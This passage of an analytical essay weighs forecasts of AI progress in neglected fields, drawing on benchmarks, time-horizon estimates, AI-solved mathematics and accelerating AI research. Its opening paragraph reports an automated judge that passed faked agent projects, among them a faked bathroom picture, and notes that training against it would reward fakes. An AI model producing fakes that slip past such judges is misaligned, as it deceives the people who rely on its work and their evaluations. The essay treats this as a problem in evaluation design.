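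The Center's attempt to automate the grading shows why such fields are expensive to train for. It tuned an AI judge on older models, but the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3%. To catch the faked bathroom picture, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect it, which takes computer skills that agents lack. A developer who trained a model against this judge would reward fakes. Scores rose quickly anyway, which suggests that a good part of the improvement carried over from other training, though developers may have paid people to build and grade similar projects.

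A very high score would not disprove the on-the-job forecast. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the benchmark projects are well defined and relatively self-contained, so an agent that could do them all might still be unable to do a whole digital job.

### Whether scores in different fields rise together

If one general ability determines scores in all fields, models will get better in a neglected niche whenever that ability improves. Newer models usually beat older ones in many fields, and Epoch AI combines benchmarks into a single index of capability. But any two things that grow over time will rise together, as children's height and vocabulary do, even if neither affects the other. Comparing models from the same period is a better test for a general ability.

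Such comparisons give mixed results. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall on GDPx but did badly at software engineering. But Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored within a point of each other on Agents' Last Exam, and Anthropic reports that both scored about 21% on the Remote Labor Index.

Agents with similar scores in Python did very differently in the obscure programming languages, but they ranked in a similar order in each of them, and larger models generally did better than smaller ones. These results may therefore be compatible with a general ability. The agents may have differed in it all along, with the Python test too easy or too well rehearsed to show it. If so, a developer can learn more about how a model will do in a neglected field from a few unfamiliar tasks than from a popular benchmark.

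General scores are a poor guide to how much real work an agent can do unaided. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of models' time horizons based on Epoch's index with data on agents' work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times what OpenAI observed and 41 times what Google observed. Either factor is about five doublings, so with a four-month doubling time, real work at these companies would trail benchmarks by about 20 months. Naam also finds that the gap is widening, which would lengthen the delay.

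METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures tasks by how long they take a newcomer, such as a freelancer who has never seen the project. This accounts for part of the gap, because an experienced employee may need much less time. If employees work five times as fast as newcomers on their own projects, a task that takes an employee one hour counts as a five-hour task on METR's scale. The rest of the gap may come from messier goals and stricter judges, since METR found that agents do worse in both cases. The on-the-job forecast implies that the part due to experience will remain until agents can retain what they learn.

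### Proofs in fields with few experts

AI has solved mathematical problems that few people are qualified to work on. Aaronson's *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* lists results from an internal OpenAI model that solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science in summer 2026. One result shows that even rough approximations are hard to compute for the closest vector problem, the task of finding the lattice point nearest to a given point.

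Another concerns quantum games, in which a referee asks two players separate questions and the players can't communicate but may share entangled particles. If they can win one game at most 90% of the time, they have at most a 0.5% chance of winning 50 games played one after another with fresh questions. When the referee asks all 50 pairs of questions at once, the players can coordinate their answers across games, which makes it much harder to prove that their chance of winning them all falls as the number of games grows. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) recalls spending a couple of years on this problem in graduate school and counts the results among his proudest work.

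Developers train models heavily in mathematics, but they are unlikely to have built many exercises on entangled players, so the ability must have carried over from mathematics in general. The fact that few people have expertise in a field is therefore not a barrier by itself, as the attack on HAWK also suggested.

How strongly this supports the delay forecast depends on how broad a domain is. If practice in mathematics counts as practice for every branch of it, the paid-training forecast also predicts success with quantum games. The two forecasts differ only for fields far from anything developers have trained models on, and signalling is a better example of such a field than any branch of mathematics.

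Mathematics is also unusually easy to check. A computer can verify a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, and it can often verify a counterexample. An ordinary written proof still needs expert readers, but the definitions are public and the answer doesn't depend on local custom. The 2026 proofs are strong evidence about rare, difficult and checkable fields, but weak evidence about work that depends on private knowledge.

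### AI research and its effect on every other field

AI research is a specialised domain too, with few practitioners and much of its knowledge inside companies. Automating it would affect all other specialised domains. If research went twice as fast and every doubling time halved, a niche's 16-month delay would shrink to eight months. Fields that need exercises written by human experts would gain less, because faster AI research wouldn't give those experts more time to write them. If agents do worse in niches because they can't learn on the job, faster research might give them that ability sooner.

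*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures one part of research skill: choosing experiments and interpreting their results. Each model proposes experiments on a fixed research problem, and the same coding agent runs them for every model. Each of the eight tasks has a budget of 40 hours on an H100 chip. The best human expert needed 2.3 times as much computation as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Claude cost about one thirtieth as much per run as the experts did.

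This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Yet models' final scores still double only about every 14.6 months. Diminishing returns could explain the difference. Suppose that doubling the computation adds four points to an expert's score early on but only one point later. Beating the expert by four points is then equivalent to doubling the computation early on, but to multiplying it by 16 later. Steady improvement in scores can therefore look like a sudden speed-up in efficiency.

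*TasteVal* also gives models the problem to work on, so it doesn't test the kind of judgement that most models lacked when they compared research proposals.

Agents' performance inside AI companies is just as uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that agents working without human help completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. A lack of interest from developers can't easily explain the failures on inference tasks, because AI companies need inference code every day.

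Agents nevertheless do a growing share of the research. Using ratings from its own models, Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Also in September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. People still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

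METR examined the speed of progress at Anthropic and concluded that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR thinks AI's own contribution probably explains most of the speed-up. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of what METR saw had several plausible interpretations.

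The doubled rate is also based partly on Epoch's index. If benchmarks favour checkable work, progress in a field like signalling may have sped up by much less than a factor of two. METR (2026) found Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 at verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

### How the forecasts fit 2025 and 2026

AI improved at software tasks faster than informed people expected. In January 2026 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon on software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. By March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) had described this forecast as much too conservative. By November the best models were handling tasks about a working week long, though the set of tasks had changed.

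Extrapolating the newer trend worked better. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) found that eight later models all exceeded the earlier trend, by a median factor of 3.6. Using models released up to April, it projected that the time horizon would reach a work week around December 2026, which was about right.

The delay forecast matched the results in niches where a program can check the answer. Anthropic's models quickly got much better at breaking weak ciphers, Moonshot's model kept most of its hacking gains without the security material, and the strongest agents mastered obscure languages that developers had little reason to train for. These results should not have happened if the paid-training forecast applied to every narrow subject separately.

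The paid-training forecast remains plausible in a weaker form, where each domain is as broad as programming or mathematics. It is a better explanation than the delay forecast for the poor results on judging research. But it is hard to test, because publishing a benchmark in a neglected field may lead developers to start training for that field, and they rarely disclose whether they have.

The evidence for the forecast about on-the-job learning is the gap between agents' performance on benchmarks and on real work, which remained large through 2026 and may have grown. But messy goals or poor planning could produce the same gap, and no widely used agent yet learns on the job as a person does, so we have none to compare today's agents with.

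Progress in a niche may also come in jumps, which makes the forecasts harder to tell apart. After the attack on HAWK, the cryptographer Matthew Green compared research with AI models to wading in a pond where the bottom suddenly drops away. The model gives real support up to a certain point, after which the researcher has to work without its help. Green can easily find that point in advanced research, but also senses that it is slowly moving outwards.

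METR's data show a similar pattern. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Agents can therefore succeed at some tasks and fail at others of similar length, and a small field's main tasks could all be ones they fail. Agents would then seem to make no progress in that field for a year or more, until one new model could do most of the work. Someone who saw only the scores could easily conclude that a developer had paid for training in that field.
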